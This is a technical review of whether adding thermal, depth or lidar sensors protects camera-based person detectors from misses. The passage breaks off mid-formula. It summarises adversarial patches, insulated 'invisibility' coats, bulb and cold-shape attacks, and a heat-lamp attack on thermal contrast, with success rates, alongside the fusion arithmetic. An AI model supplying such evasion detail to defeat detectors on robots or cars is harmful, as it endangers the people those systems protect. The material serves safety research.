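# Whether thermal, depth or multi-sensor fusion removes the vulnerability of camera person detectors

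## What do thermal cameras, depth cameras and lidar add to a camera that looks for people?

A person detector is a trained neural network that marks where people are in sensor data and gives each mark a confidence score. Most work on ordinary colour images. Mobile robots, automatic brakes in cars, surveillance systems and machines that share a floor with workers rely on person detectors to trigger a stop, a slowdown or an alarm when a person is there. The serious error is a miss, in which the detector reports nothing for a person in plain view.

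A detector can miss people for two reasons that ordinary accuracy tests tend to overlook. Someone may wear or carry a pattern designed to defeat it, or conditions on site may differ from those in the training images. A common response to both problems is to add a different kind of sensor. A thermal camera images the long-wave infrared radiation that surfaces give off. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in its view. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a set of 3D points, called a point cloud. How well this works depends on what the sensors measure and how the system combines their data, a process called fusion.

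### From pixels to scored boxes, and how the score fails

YOLOv2, an older detector with a simple layout, passes the image through layers that shrink it to a grid 32 times coarser, so a 416 by 416 pixel image becomes 13 by 13 cells. The network makes five predictions per cell, 845 in all. Each prediction holds the position and size of a box, a score for whether the box contains any object, and a score for each class of object, such as "person". Software then discards every box below a fixed confidence threshold and, where several boxes overlap, keeps the highest-scoring one. The robot's controller receives only the remaining boxes, so if the threshold is 0.4, it cannot distinguish a person who scores 0.35 from empty floor.

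The score is a learned function of pixel values. Training adjusts millions of weights until pictures of people in the training set score high, and no separate step checks for a head or legs. This makes the detector vulnerable to an adversarial patch, a pattern or object optimised so that a detector misses whatever carries it. The optimisation works like training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the pattern's colours change in small steps to lower the score across many pictures of people.

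In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, showed that a person could hide from YOLOv2 behind a printed patch about 40 cm square. When they pasted the patch into photographs, the detector found 26% of the people, compared with 87% when a patch of random noise was in the same place. Covering part of the body therefore lowered detection by about 13 points, and the optimised pattern lowered it by another 61. They published example footage of the printed patch but no miss rate for it.

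Natural shift, where conditions of use differ from training conditions without anyone attacking the system, can lower the score just as far. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three cars at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road at night. Two of the three never slowed when the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, although both had slowed for plain black clothes in some lighting. The speed table in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a summary of the study by the road-safety institute IIHS, shows that under the same modest street lighting, one car cut its speed by 95% for a dummy in white but did not slow for the dummy with strips. All three cars used cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the two that failed had a second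 sensor. The cause is unclear, and braking depends on more than detection.

The effect of clothing also varies between systems. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested four cars, five times per condition, using a dummy with and without the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road crews wear. At night, one car avoided two collisions in five without the high-visibility clothing and none with it. Two others did better with it, and the fourth avoided all five collisions either way. By day the clothing did no harm. Five runs per condition are too few to estimate a rate, but a drop to zero with clothing designed to make people easier to see is hard to dismiss.

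*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) describes a test closer to the robot case. It used 200 rendered construction scenes, keeping everything fixed except the poses of the human figures, which first stood and then took poses from site footage, including kneeling and bending. The detector found only 54.6% of the standing people, and the share fell by about 17 percentage points when the poses changed. Crouching people take up less of the image, but size explained only part of the gap. In a smaller, uncluttered subset, the gap was 29 points, and matching the height of the boxes around people reduced it to between 18 and 25. The images were synthetic, and the detector, first trained on a large general image collection, had been adapted to construction sites with only 200 photographs, so the test is better evidence for the direction of the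 effect than for its size.

### Heat, distance and laser returns

Every surface radiates power per unit area equal to εσT⁴, where T is its absolute temperature, σ is a constant and ε, the emissivity, is how well it radiates compared with a perfect emitter. Skin at 33 °C therefore radiates about 19% more than a wall at 20 °C of the same emissivity, whether it is dark or light. A thermal camera turns the long-wave part of this radiation into an image with one number per pixel and no colour. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk, 2026) describes a rescue-robot sensor rig that combines a lidar and a colour camera with a thermal camera, included because it does not depend on lighting.

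Ink changes which visible wavelengths a cloth reflects but hardly changes its temperature or emissivity, so a printed pattern mostly disappears in the thermal image. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) simulates clothing on this basis, letting printed fabric take any colour but taking its thermal value from the body underneath. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Thermal Topology Collapse* that even a pattern made from warm or cold material loses its fine detail, because heat spreads sideways and thermal cameras have low resolution. A thermal detector can still be attacked, because it too is a trained network that outputs a score, and materials that alter surface heat can change that score.

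Depth cameras work in one of three ways:

- A timed-light camera sends out light and measures how long it takes to return. Distance is the speed of light times the delay, divided by two, so a person 3 m away corresponds to a delay of 20 billionths of a second.
- A projected-pattern camera throws known dots or stripes on the scene and views them from slightly to one side. The nearer the surface, the further the pattern shifts in the image, and geometry converts the shift into distance.
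- A stereo camera finds the same spot in the images from two lenses. Distance equals the focal length in pixels times the gap between the lenses, divided by the shift between the two images.

Lidar and most depth cameras emit their own light, usually near-infrared. They still record the shape of the body when a printed pattern changes how much of that light comes back, though very dark material may return too little to measure.

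Stereo differs because it still relies on ordinary images. It matches texture between two pictures, so a printed pattern often helps, because plain cloth offers little to match, but a repeating pattern can produce wrong matches. Poor light degrades both images. Stereo also loses precision quickly with range. With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 10 cm apart, a matching error of one pixel changes the measured distance by about 16 cm for a surface at 3 m and by 2 m for one at 10 m. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) similarly found in a laboratory comparison that a depth camera gave denser and more accurate measurements than a lidar close up, but noisier ones about 10 m from a wall.

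A lidar sweeps laser pulses across the scene and records the positions they reflect from as a point cloud. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, a study of attacks on self-driving software, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out that a sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it can affect a camera but barely affects a point cloud. The lidar also records the intensity of each return, which does reveal reflective material, but the positions outline a body.

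Lidar's weakness is that its data is sparse. Kramer's rig used a dense 128-channel lidar, but it still recorded an average of only 135 points on a person at 5 to 10 m and 9 points at 25 to 30 m. Nine points could come from a person or a post. A colour or thermal image gives much more detail for telling them apart, which is the ordinary engineering reason for fusion, independent of any attack.

### One person in an aisle, four designs

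Suppose a person stands in a warehouse aisle in front of a robot with a colour camera and a thermal camera. A visible-thermal detector uses both cameras' images and can combine them at several stages of processing.

In early fusion, the system stacks the raw colour and thermal images so that every pixel holds four numbers: red, green, blue and heat. One network processes the stack and gives the person one score. The two images have to line up, or the person's heat appears beside their colour image. The system has no separate thermal result to fall back on, because the network combines the pattern on the person's shirt with the warmth of their face from the first layer.

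Mid fusion first processes the two images in separate streams, each of which turns its image into features, grids of numbers that respond to edges, outlines and body parts. The network then merges the features, and its later layers compute a single score. Training sets how much each stream affects that score. In *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021) found that mid fusion was generally the best of the standard designs they compared, even on image pairs that did not line up.

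Late fusion runs two complete detectors and merges their finished boxes. Chen and colleagues give a worked case in which the colour detector scores a person 0.80 and the thermal detector scores the same person 0.70. Keeping the higher score gives 0.80. Averaging gives 0.75, which is odd, since a second sensor has just confirmed the first and the confidence has dropped. Their own method treats the scores as probabilities and combines them by Bayes' rule:

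p(person | both) ∝ p(person | colour) × p(person | thermal) / p(person)

If "person" and "no person" are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a person is there is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 0.90. The rule is exact only if the two measurements are independent given whether a person is there.

The choice of rule matters more when one sensor fails. The right-hand column applies each rule to an invented example in which the same person wears a patch that lowers the colour score to 0.05 and leaves the thermal score at 0.70.

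| How late fusion merges the scores | Ordinary clothes (0.80 and 0.70) | Patch on the colour side (0.05 and 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the higher score | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average the scores | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Bayes' rule, as in Chen and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.11 |

At a threshold of 0.6, only the first rule still reports the person. If the colour detector produces no box at all, though, Chen's method uses the thermal score alone and the person's score stays at 0.70. Although the thermal data is the same in every case, a confident non-person result from the deceived colour detector is more harmful than a missing box.

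Zhu and colleagues count independent detectors as a fourth design. The colour and thermal networks run separately, without merging their scores, so the robot needs a rule for when they disagree. An OR rule treats a person as present if either detector reports one, while an AND rule requires both to report one.

Systems with lidar use the same vocabulary. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, says that early fusion projects the laser points into the camera image before the network extracts features, while late fusion pairs lidar boxes with camera boxes that overlap. Actual designs can combine elements of both. The detector that Kramer and colleagues propose first finds people in the colour and thermal images, then uses those finished outlines to attach an extra number to each laser point, and lets a lidar network draw the final boxes.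 They call it early fusion, but the label matters less here than which sensor's errors can reach the final score.

### How tests count misses

Recall is the share of real people the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported people who are real. A detection usually counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area the two cover. Raising the confidence threshold removes false alarms but adds misses. Average precision (AP) summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds in one number from 0 to 100%.

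A machine, however, runs its detector at one threshold. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) notes that a fixed threshold gives different recall and false-alarm rates under blur, noise or fog, so a threshold chosen on clear images can become wrong without anyone noticing.

Attack studies mostly report the attack success rate, the share of people the detector misses under attack. This should be compared with a baseline, the share it misses without an attack. When Zhu and colleagues filmed volunteers in ordinary clothes, their detectors missed between 9% and 20% of them at a threshold of 0.6. An attack success rate of 30% on such a detector would include many people it would have missed anyway. The fused detectors had higher baselines (15% to 20%) than the single-sensor ones (9% and 12%), but they were also of an older type.

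Results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has access to the detector's internals and can optimise against them directly, which isn't possible in a black-box test. An attack transfers if it was optimised on one detector but also works on another. Attackers without access to the target detector usually have to rely on transfer. Thys and colleagues acknowledged that their 2019 patch transferred poorly to a detector of a different design.

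### The claim in two versions

There is decent evidence that adding sensors reduces misses, with some exceptions. On the rescue data of Kramer and colleagues, the best lidar-only detector reached an average precision (AP) of 53.4, the best detector with lidar and colour reached 60.5, and their own detector with all three sensors reached 65.4. These three detectors differ in network design as well as in sensors. Adding thermal images to the lidar-and-colour detector, without otherwise changing its design, raised its AP from 60.5 to 60.7. The same addition raised a weaker design from 43.7 to 51.4. For people lying down, a lidar-only detector had the highest score of all the detectors compared, 23.8.

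Weather can also change which sensors work best. In *CLIFE* (2026), a roadside system that tracks pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, camera and lidar together gave the best tracking accuracy in sun and under cloud, but lidar alone was best in light rain.

A detector with added sensors can still be vulnerable if its fusion method combines their outputs badly. In the table above, two reasonable-looking rules fail despite a good thermal score. Many people nonetheless assume that added sensors remove the vulnerability, though few say so outright. Zhu and colleagues write that combined detectors are "commonly assumed to be relatively robust", and Cao and colleagues describe fusion as a widely recognised general defence for self-driving cars. Cao and colleagues explain that if an attacker cannot deceive every sensor at once, some fusion method could always rely on the sensor that still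 works. This inference is sound, but it shows only that a suitable method exists.

The argument is also about attackers, and natural shift can affect every sensor. Kramer and colleagues retrained all ten of their detectors without the examples of people lying down. Every person in the test was hit by at least five laser points and was no more than half hidden by someone nearer in the colour image. The AP for lying people fell to 0.3 or less in every detector, whether it used one, two or three sensors, while the overall AP of the three-sensor design fell only from 65.4 to 62.4.

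## Why should two different sensors miss fewer people than one?

Sensors of different kinds tend to fail for different reasons. A colour camera misses people in the dark, and a thermal camera misses them against a background as warm as they are. Suppose a robot carries both cameras, each with its own detector that misses 1% of people, and stops if either detector reports someone. If the thermal detector is no more likely to miss the people the colour detector missed than anyone else, it misses only 1% of them. The robot then fails to stop for 1 person in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 using either camera alone.

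Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, applies this multiplication to self-driving cars. He wrote for Intel, which had a commercial interest in the conclusion. He proposes a car with two sensing subsystems, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. If each makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 10,000, both do so in the same hour once in 100 million hours. The argument also makes testing practical. Weast estimates that 100 vehicles could demonstrate the one-in-10,000 figure in a few months, while *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that checking a whole system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving.

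The benefit of a second sensor depends on whether the two sensors fail independently, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives reasons for assuming that they nearly do. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar may report ghosts, which are false detections caused by reflections from particles in the air. However, fog and rain can also weaken lidar's laser returns (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*), and a lidar that gets too few returns from a person can miss that person too.

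### Misses against false stops

The robot above uses an OR rule, so it misses a person only if both detectors do. Under an AND rule, it would miss a person if either detector did. If each detector independently misses 1% of people, the AND rule misses 1% + 1% − 0.01% = 1.99%, roughly double the miss rate of one detector.

An AND rule causes fewer false stops. Suppose each detector reports a person in 1% of views of an empty aisle, again independently. In 10,000 such views, one detector would stop the robot 100 times, an OR rule 199 times and an AND rule once. For cars, Weast treats false alarms mainly as a matter of comfort, provided other drivers keep their distance. In a warehouse, though, someone will want to reduce frequent false stops, and the obvious way is to raise the confidence thresholds. If that doubles each detector's miss rate to 2%, the OR rule misses 1 person in 2,500 instead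 of 1 in 10,000. This is still far better than one detector, but a fair comparison has to set the OR pair and the single detector to produce the same number of false stops.

A third sensor eases the trade-off between misses and false alarms. If the robot stops when at least two of three independent detectors report a person, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both about 0.03%.

### When the misses coincide

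Let p be the miss rate of each detector. If the two always missed the same people, the joint miss rate would be p, and if their misses were independent it would be p². The correlation r measures how far the true figure lies from p² towards p, which gives

joint miss = p² + r · p(1 − p)

With p = 1% and r = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 920. If the colour detector has missed someone, the thermal detector's chance of missing the same person is about 11% instead of 1%.

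| Correlation r | OR rule misses | AND rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 1.99% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 1.98% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 | 1.89% |
| 0.25 | 1 in 390 | 1.74% |
| 0.6 | 1 in 170 | 1.40% |
| 1 (always the same people) | 1 in 100 | 1.00% |

The correlation between the detectors' errors matters more as the detectors improve, because p² shrinks faster than r · p. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...* that a correlation of only 0.01 limits the gain from a second subsystem to a factor of about 100, however rare each one's errors are.

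They also measured correlations on small image-recognition tasks. When two networks classified the same handwritten letters, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Giving the networks different layouts or starting weights changed this very little. Training them on separate sets of images lowered the correlation to 0.58 but made them slightly less accurate. On the one-eighth of images where the networks were most certain, the correlation was close to 1, so when one was wrong, the other almost always was too. Mislabelled or ambiguous images would produce this pattern.

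Giving the networks different inputs helped more. When five networks each saw a 3D digit from a different angle, the average correlation between their errors fell to about 0.25. Each network was wrong on 18% to 30% of the digits. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong together on about 0.1% of digits, but this happened on 3%. These were toy problems, and five views of a digit differ less than a colour image and a heat image do, so the numbers do not transfer to person detectors. The results still show that the errors of separate networks can be far from independent even when their inputs differ.

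Engineers who work with simpler safety equipment face the same problem and describe it with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with other components. In the calculation above, a small beta factor has nearly the same effect as r. *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, a page from the safety consultancy exida, quotes a range of 1% to 10% for field equipment from the international standard IEC 61508. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested 15% for fire and gas detectors, where an industry handbook had given 7%. Rates varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment. Most of this evidence concerns faulty or badly maintained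 devices, whereas a person detector can miss someone even when all its parts are working. Still, Hauge and colleagues concluded that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic, even though devices such as gas detectors are much simpler than neural networks.

### What separate test results can establish

Manufacturers and researchers often test each detector separately. If one misses a share a of people and the other a share b, those two numbers do not determine the joint miss rate. They only set limits:

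max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint miss ≤ min(a, b)

The upper limit holds because the better detector misses everyone that both detectors miss. The lower limit applies when the two detectors' miss rates add up to more than 100%, because both must then miss some of the same people. If an attack makes one detector miss 80% of people and the other 70%, an OR rule misses between 50% and 70%.

Zhu and colleagues' single-sensor detectors missed 9% and 12% of people in ordinary clothes. If the misses were independent, the share of people missed by both detectors would be 1.1%, but the two individual miss rates alone are consistent with any share from zero to 9%.

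The upper limit is also the most dependable part of the case for redundancy, because it requires no assumption about correlation. If the thresholds stay the same, adding a detector under an OR rule never increases misses. Even if a patch defeats the colour detector completely, the robot still stops for everyone the thermal detector finds. How many people that covers depends on the thermal detector, and no pattern that affects only the colour detector can reduce it.

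Narrowing the range requires running both detectors on the same people and counting those whom both miss. Gottschalk and colleagues give formulas for the size of such a test. To show with 95% confidence that a pair misses no more than 1 person in 10,000, a direct test needs about 30,000 people with no joint misses. If the detectors' misses were known to be independent, about 370 people per detector would be enough, again with no misses. But showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as many people as the direct test. The smaller test is therefore enough only if there is some other reason to believe in independence, such as physics.

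Machinery standards also treat a combination of sensors as something to check in its own right. IEC's draft *Safety of machinery* (2026), which covers sensors that protect people, has separate clauses on detection and on environmental conditions after fusion, and a table of the highest performance class allowed for a system that combines two sensors.

### Causes that reach both sensors

Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, a set of teaching slides on risk assessment, explains a shared failure by a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is why one item failed, and the coupling factor is why others failed with it. Analysts find coupling factors largely by looking for similarities between the items, such as the same design, software, environment or location. In one example, rising humidity makes every gas detector in a room more likely to fail, though not all at the same moment.

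The most obvious similarity between a robot's sensors is their location. The cameras and lidar usually sit close together and face the same way, so a loaded pallet that hides someone's legs from one also hides them from the others. A steel shelf likewise blocks visible light, body heat and laser pulses.

Unusual posture is a different problem because it depends on what the networks have learned. A person lying on the floor is as warm and solid as one standing up, so the sensors may record them well. But when Kramer and colleagues removed lying people from the training data, all ten of their detectors failed on them, whatever sensors they used. Labels can also make detectors miss the same people. If annotators mark people in the colour images and copy the boxes to the thermal ones, a person hidden by darkness in the colour image has no label in either. Training then teaches both networks to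 treat that person as background, even if the thermal image shows them clearly.

Possenti and colleagues, who write about road vehicles, also describe faults outside the sensors themselves. Software can freeze or delay data before fusion, and a calibration error can shift one sensor's measurements relative to another's while each still appears to work normally. Under an OR rule, such a shift mostly makes the person's reported position slightly wrong, but a system that reports only people whose colour and thermal boxes overlap could miss them altogether.

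A shared cause can make two detectors miss the same person more often even if it blinds neither of them. Suppose that in one encounter out of ten the person is crouching and half hidden, that each detector then misses 10% of people, and that neither misses anyone otherwise. Each detector's overall miss rate is 1%, as before. Even if their misses are fully independent within the difficult encounters, both detectors miss 1 person in 1,000. This is ten times the result of multiplying their overall miss rates, because the same encounters are difficult for both.

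An attacker can make both detectors fail together on purpose, as Zhu and colleagues did by designing clothing to defeat both a colour and a thermal detector. Independence is more plausible when the misses are accidental, since darkness and a warm wall have no tendency to occur together. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 wears something that defeats both detectors, and that the detectors miss everyone else independently at 1% each. The joint miss rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 910, and the person in that clothing is missed every time. Testing the detectors separately would barely reveal the change, because each one's miss rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%. A correlation measured on ordinary staff therefore has little bearing on a site where somebody wants to pass the robot unseen.

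Attackers may not need to deceive each sensor fully. Khan and colleagues note that the whole system depends on the step that reconciles conflicting sensor data, which makes that step a target too.

### Why the calculation does not carry over to mid fusion

The arithmetic so far applies only when there are two yes-or-no answers and a fixed rule for combining them. Gottschalk and colleagues require each of their redundant subsystems to be able to trigger a detection by itself, with no fusion or filtering in between. Separate detectors combined by an OR rule meet this condition, but a detector with mid fusion does not, because it produces a single score, with no separate thermal answer that could be right when the colour answer is wrong.

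Instead of applying a fixed OR or AND rule, a fusion network can weigh the evidence from each stream. In a drastically simplified network, each stream supplies +1 as evidence for a person or −1 as evidence against, and the network reports a person when the weighted sum is above zero. Suppose training has set the colour weight to 3 and the thermal weight to 1. A patch that turns the colour evidence to −1 gives −3 + 1 = −2, so the network misses the person despite perfect thermal evidence. If the weights are swapped, the sum is −1 + 3 = 2 and the network finds the person, but it would now miss someone whose heat was hidden. In a real network, the influence of each stream also varies from image to image, so the same detector can behave like an OR rule for one person and ignore the thermal image for the next.

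The guarantee from the previous bounds also no longer holds. A fused network can miss a person whom a colour detector and a thermal detector would each have found alone.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* that networks combining a camera with lidar to detect objects on the road were usually more accurate than single-sensor networks and more robust to attacks on one sensor. But the two channels were not independent. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, could reduce robustness to attacks on one channel when it covered only the other, whereas retraining one of two separate detectors does not change the other.

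Gottschalk and colleagues see no alternative to direct testing for a single network that takes in data from all the sensors. To show that such a network has a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a manufacturer would still need to test it on 30,000 people.

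## Can a thermal person detector be made to miss someone?

When an attack makes a colour detector miss someone, a thermal detector can help only if it still detects that person. Researchers have pushed thermal detectors' confidence scores for real people below the detection threshold in two ways. Some change the body's heat pattern with something the person wears or carries. Others put a hot object elsewhere in the camera's view.

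### Breaking up a heat outline

A thermal camera records the outermost surface, which on a dressed person is mostly cloth warmed by the body. A small heater makes part of that surface brighter in the image. Insulation slows heat loss from the body, so the cloth over it settles closer to air temperature and looks dark. Material with low emissivity also looks dark, even at body warmth, because it gives off little radiation and mostly reflects the surroundings. In a room at 20 °C, cloth at 30 °C with an emissivity of 0.95 appears within a degree of its true temperature, while metal foil at 30 °C with an emissivity of 0.1 appears at about 21 °C, nearly the same as the wall behind it.

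The detector learned from its training images to recognize a person as a connected warm shape, and well-placed cold areas interrupt that shape. Hu and colleagues mapped which parts of a thermal image the network responded to. For an ordinary pedestrian, the response was concentrated on the torso. When they added cold patches, the response weakened and spread out but did not shift to another object.

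Fine texture is of little use for fooling a thermal detector, because heat spreads and the camera's resolution is low. The thermal camera that took one widely used set of street images has 640 pixels across a 45-degree view, so each pixel covers about 1.3 cm of a person 10 m away and about 4 cm at 30 m. A 4 cm stripe is therefore about three pixels wide at 10 m and one pixel wide at 30 m.

Fine texture works well on a computer, where the pattern doesn't have to be reproduced in heat. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) first optimised the grey level of every pixel in a patch, which lowered the detector's average precision (AP) by 74.57%. They gave that pattern up because nobody could reproduce it in heat. A pattern made only of soft warm spots lowered AP by 64.12%. Smooth shapes are therefore useful because they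 can be reproduced on a real body, though they weaken the attack somewhat.

Too much detail can weaken a pattern even in simulation. Hu and colleagues found that cold patches with straight edges made the detector miss 52.23% of the people it had found before. Gently curved edges raised this to 62.42%, but more complicated curves lowered it to between 39% and 47%. The researchers attributed the drop to the cold area breaking into fragments.

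### From a board of bulbs to a coat

Zhu, Li and colleagues then reproduced their pattern of warm spots with small light bulbs on a hand-held board. They knew of no earlier physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector. Several people walked the same path three times, once with the board, once with a blank board of the same size and once with nothing. The 20 videos, half of them filmed indoors, gave 1,853 images for each condition, at distances of 3 to 15 m. The bulb board lowered the AP of YOLOv3, a successor to the YOLOv2 detector described earlier, by 34.48%. The blank board lowered it by 14.91%, so holding a board in front of the body accounted for more than two-fifths of the loss.

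These AP figures don't show what share of people the detector missed. AP depends on how well a detector ranks real people above false detections, so an attack that lowers every score equally leaves AP unchanged, even though more people fall below any fixed threshold. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* with their own attack, a single cold shape. In simulation, it lowered YOLOv3's average score for a person by 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, while AP fell only from 1.0 to 0.91. The same kind of attack lowered the AP of two other detectors to 0.30 and 0.21.

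A board of lit bulbs is also easy for a human guard to notice. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) replaced the bulbs with wearable blocks designed to work from several angles and without access to the detector's internals. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) used even simpler shapes. In physical tests at several distances, its lines succeeded 61.1% of the time, its triangles 61.2% and its ellipses 96.2%. The gap between the shapes is more informative than the rates, and rounded shapes again worked better.

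The best-controlled test of clothing is from August 2026. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, fixed insulating patches inside a coat that looks ordinary to the eye. They chose the positions with a 3D model of a person, so that the pattern would work from every side. Eight volunteers took part. In the main test they turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 m from a fixed camera, wearing the coat, then a coat with the same number of patches in random positions, then ordinary clothing. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector YOLOv9 missed the following shares of them:

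| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Patches in random positions | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Patches in optimised positions | 80.11% | 76.85% |

Indoors, insulation alone raised the miss rate by about 19 percentage points, and its arrangement added another 54. In simulation, the effect peaked at a medium number of patches. Earlier work by the same group found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect, perhaps because a person who appears dark all over still has a person's outline. Ordinary insulating workwear can nonetheless cause problems for detectors that combine sensors.

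The coat hid people well between 3 and 8 m, the range in which a slow robot has to decide whether to stop, but its effect dropped quickly beyond that. Crossed arms covered the pattern on the chest and lowered the share missed from 81% to 61% for people standing up. The researchers note that above about 30 °C the patches come close to body temperature and the pattern fades. Fog made little difference, and after five hours of wear the coat still hid people in 78% of images, down from 83% at the start.

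All these rates come from white-box tests on YOLOv9. The coat worked less well against detectors it had not been optimised for. YOLOv8 missed 50% of its wearers, and DINO, which uses a different kind of network, missed 19%. A second coat, optimised on three detectors at once, raised these figures to 68% and 57%. An attacker who does not know which detector a robot uses can therefore still often succeed, though less often than one who does.

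### One pattern for everyone

Many earlier attacks fitted the pattern to one person, pose or image, so each new wearer might have needed a new pattern. Hu and colleagues' *Thermal Topology Collapse*, from March 2026, describes a universal cold patch, a single arrangement of cold areas optimised over a set of pedestrians. The attack needed only the detector's output scores, not access to its internals.

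They tested the idea in simulation on nine detectors and five sets of thermal images, with a separate pattern for each combination of detector and image set. On average, the nine detectors then missed between 52.59% and 77.90% of the people they had previously detected, depending on the image set. A pattern optimised for YOLOv3 on one set and reused unchanged on the other four succeeded between 34% and 77% of the time.

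The attack's success depended heavily on the type of detector. On the main image set, it succeeded 89.91% of the time against Faster R-CNN, an older and widely used design, but only 20.20% of the time against DETR. DETR is a transformer, a network that relates every part of the image to every other part, which may make it less dependent on local outlines. Using a transformer is not a reliable defence, however, because a related one missed 72.22% of people on another image set.

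The widely quoted 92.59% success rate in physical tests has a narrower basis, since it comes from one detector (YOLOv3), one camera and 232 images taken at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 m. The detector missed everyone up to 6 m and 85% of people at the longest distance. Hu and colleagues excluded ordinary misses by counting only people the detector finds without the patches, but they did not run a physical control with cold patches in arbitrary positions. In the coat experiment, such patches alone made the detector miss about a quarter of people, so part of the 92.59% is probably due to wearing large cold areas at all. Hu and colleagues' simulation also suggests this. The best pattern from a purely random search succeeded 55.41% of the time, compared with 62.42% for the pattern from their chosen method.

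### How much the threshold matters

Yong and colleagues object that many studies count a person as missed when the detector's confidence score falls below 0.7, even though some attacks push it only slightly below that. When they re-ran a published attack in simulation, its success rate was about 95% at a threshold of 0.8 and only 10% at 0.6. An operator could defeat such an attack by lowering the threshold and accepting somewhat more false alarms.

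Their own cold shape lowers scores further, and they report it at several thresholds. A person carrying it walked towards the camera from 45 m to 15 m:

| Distance | Missed at threshold 0.5 | At 0.3 | At 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

In companion scenes at 20 to 40 m, the detector consistently found a second person who stood alongside without the shape. The attack weakens as the person comes closer and the camera picks up more detail, which helps if the robot still has time to stop. But the coat and the universal patch both worked at under 9 m, so short range does not protect against every attack. Lowering the threshold helps in every row of the table, but it also causes more false stops, which this experiment did not measure.

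Adversarial training, another defence, cut the universal patch's success rate against YOLOv3 on one image set from 86.21% to 28.16%. When Hu and colleagues optimised a new patch against the retrained detector, it succeeded 36.89% of the time. Zhu, Huang and colleagues reduced the coat's success rate much less, from 86.38% to 75.10%. They trained with only one attacked image for every nine clean ones, because larger shares lowered AP on clean images by more than 10%, while Hu and colleagues used five attacked images for every clean one. Both tests were simulations, and they suggest that retraining can help a great deal if the operator accepts lower accuracy on ordinary people.

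Attackers may also learn to change the pattern as the scene changes. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a military camouflage patch whose emissivity can be changed electrically, so it can show one pattern against buildings and another against woodland. A fixed version succeeded in 76.55% of physical tests on average, and the switching version in up to 91.55%. The second figure is a best case, so the gain from switching may be smaller than the 15-point difference. Changing emissivity also avoids the problems of heated patterns, which blur as their warmth spreads and drift with the air temperature.

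### A hot object that makes people look cold

*The Heat is On*, a study by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes an attack that, unlike those discussed so far, interferes with what happens inside the camera before the detector receives an image. The researchers used a small ceramic heat lamp of the kind sold for reptile cages, which reaches 240 °C and gives off no visible light. The person in view wore nothing special, and the researchers needed no access to the camera or the detector.

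The effect on people comes from equalisation, the step that sets the contrast. A raw thermal image has thousands of possible values per pixel, while the detector usually receives only 256 grey levels. Many cameras use plateau equalisation, which gives more grey levels to the parts of the scene that need them. It counts how many pixels have each raw value, clips the highest counts at a fixed plateau limit and redistributes the excess. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, when no count reaches the limit there is nothing to redistribute, and the camera falls back on a linear scale from the coldest pixel to the hottest:

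grey level = α × 255 × (raw value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

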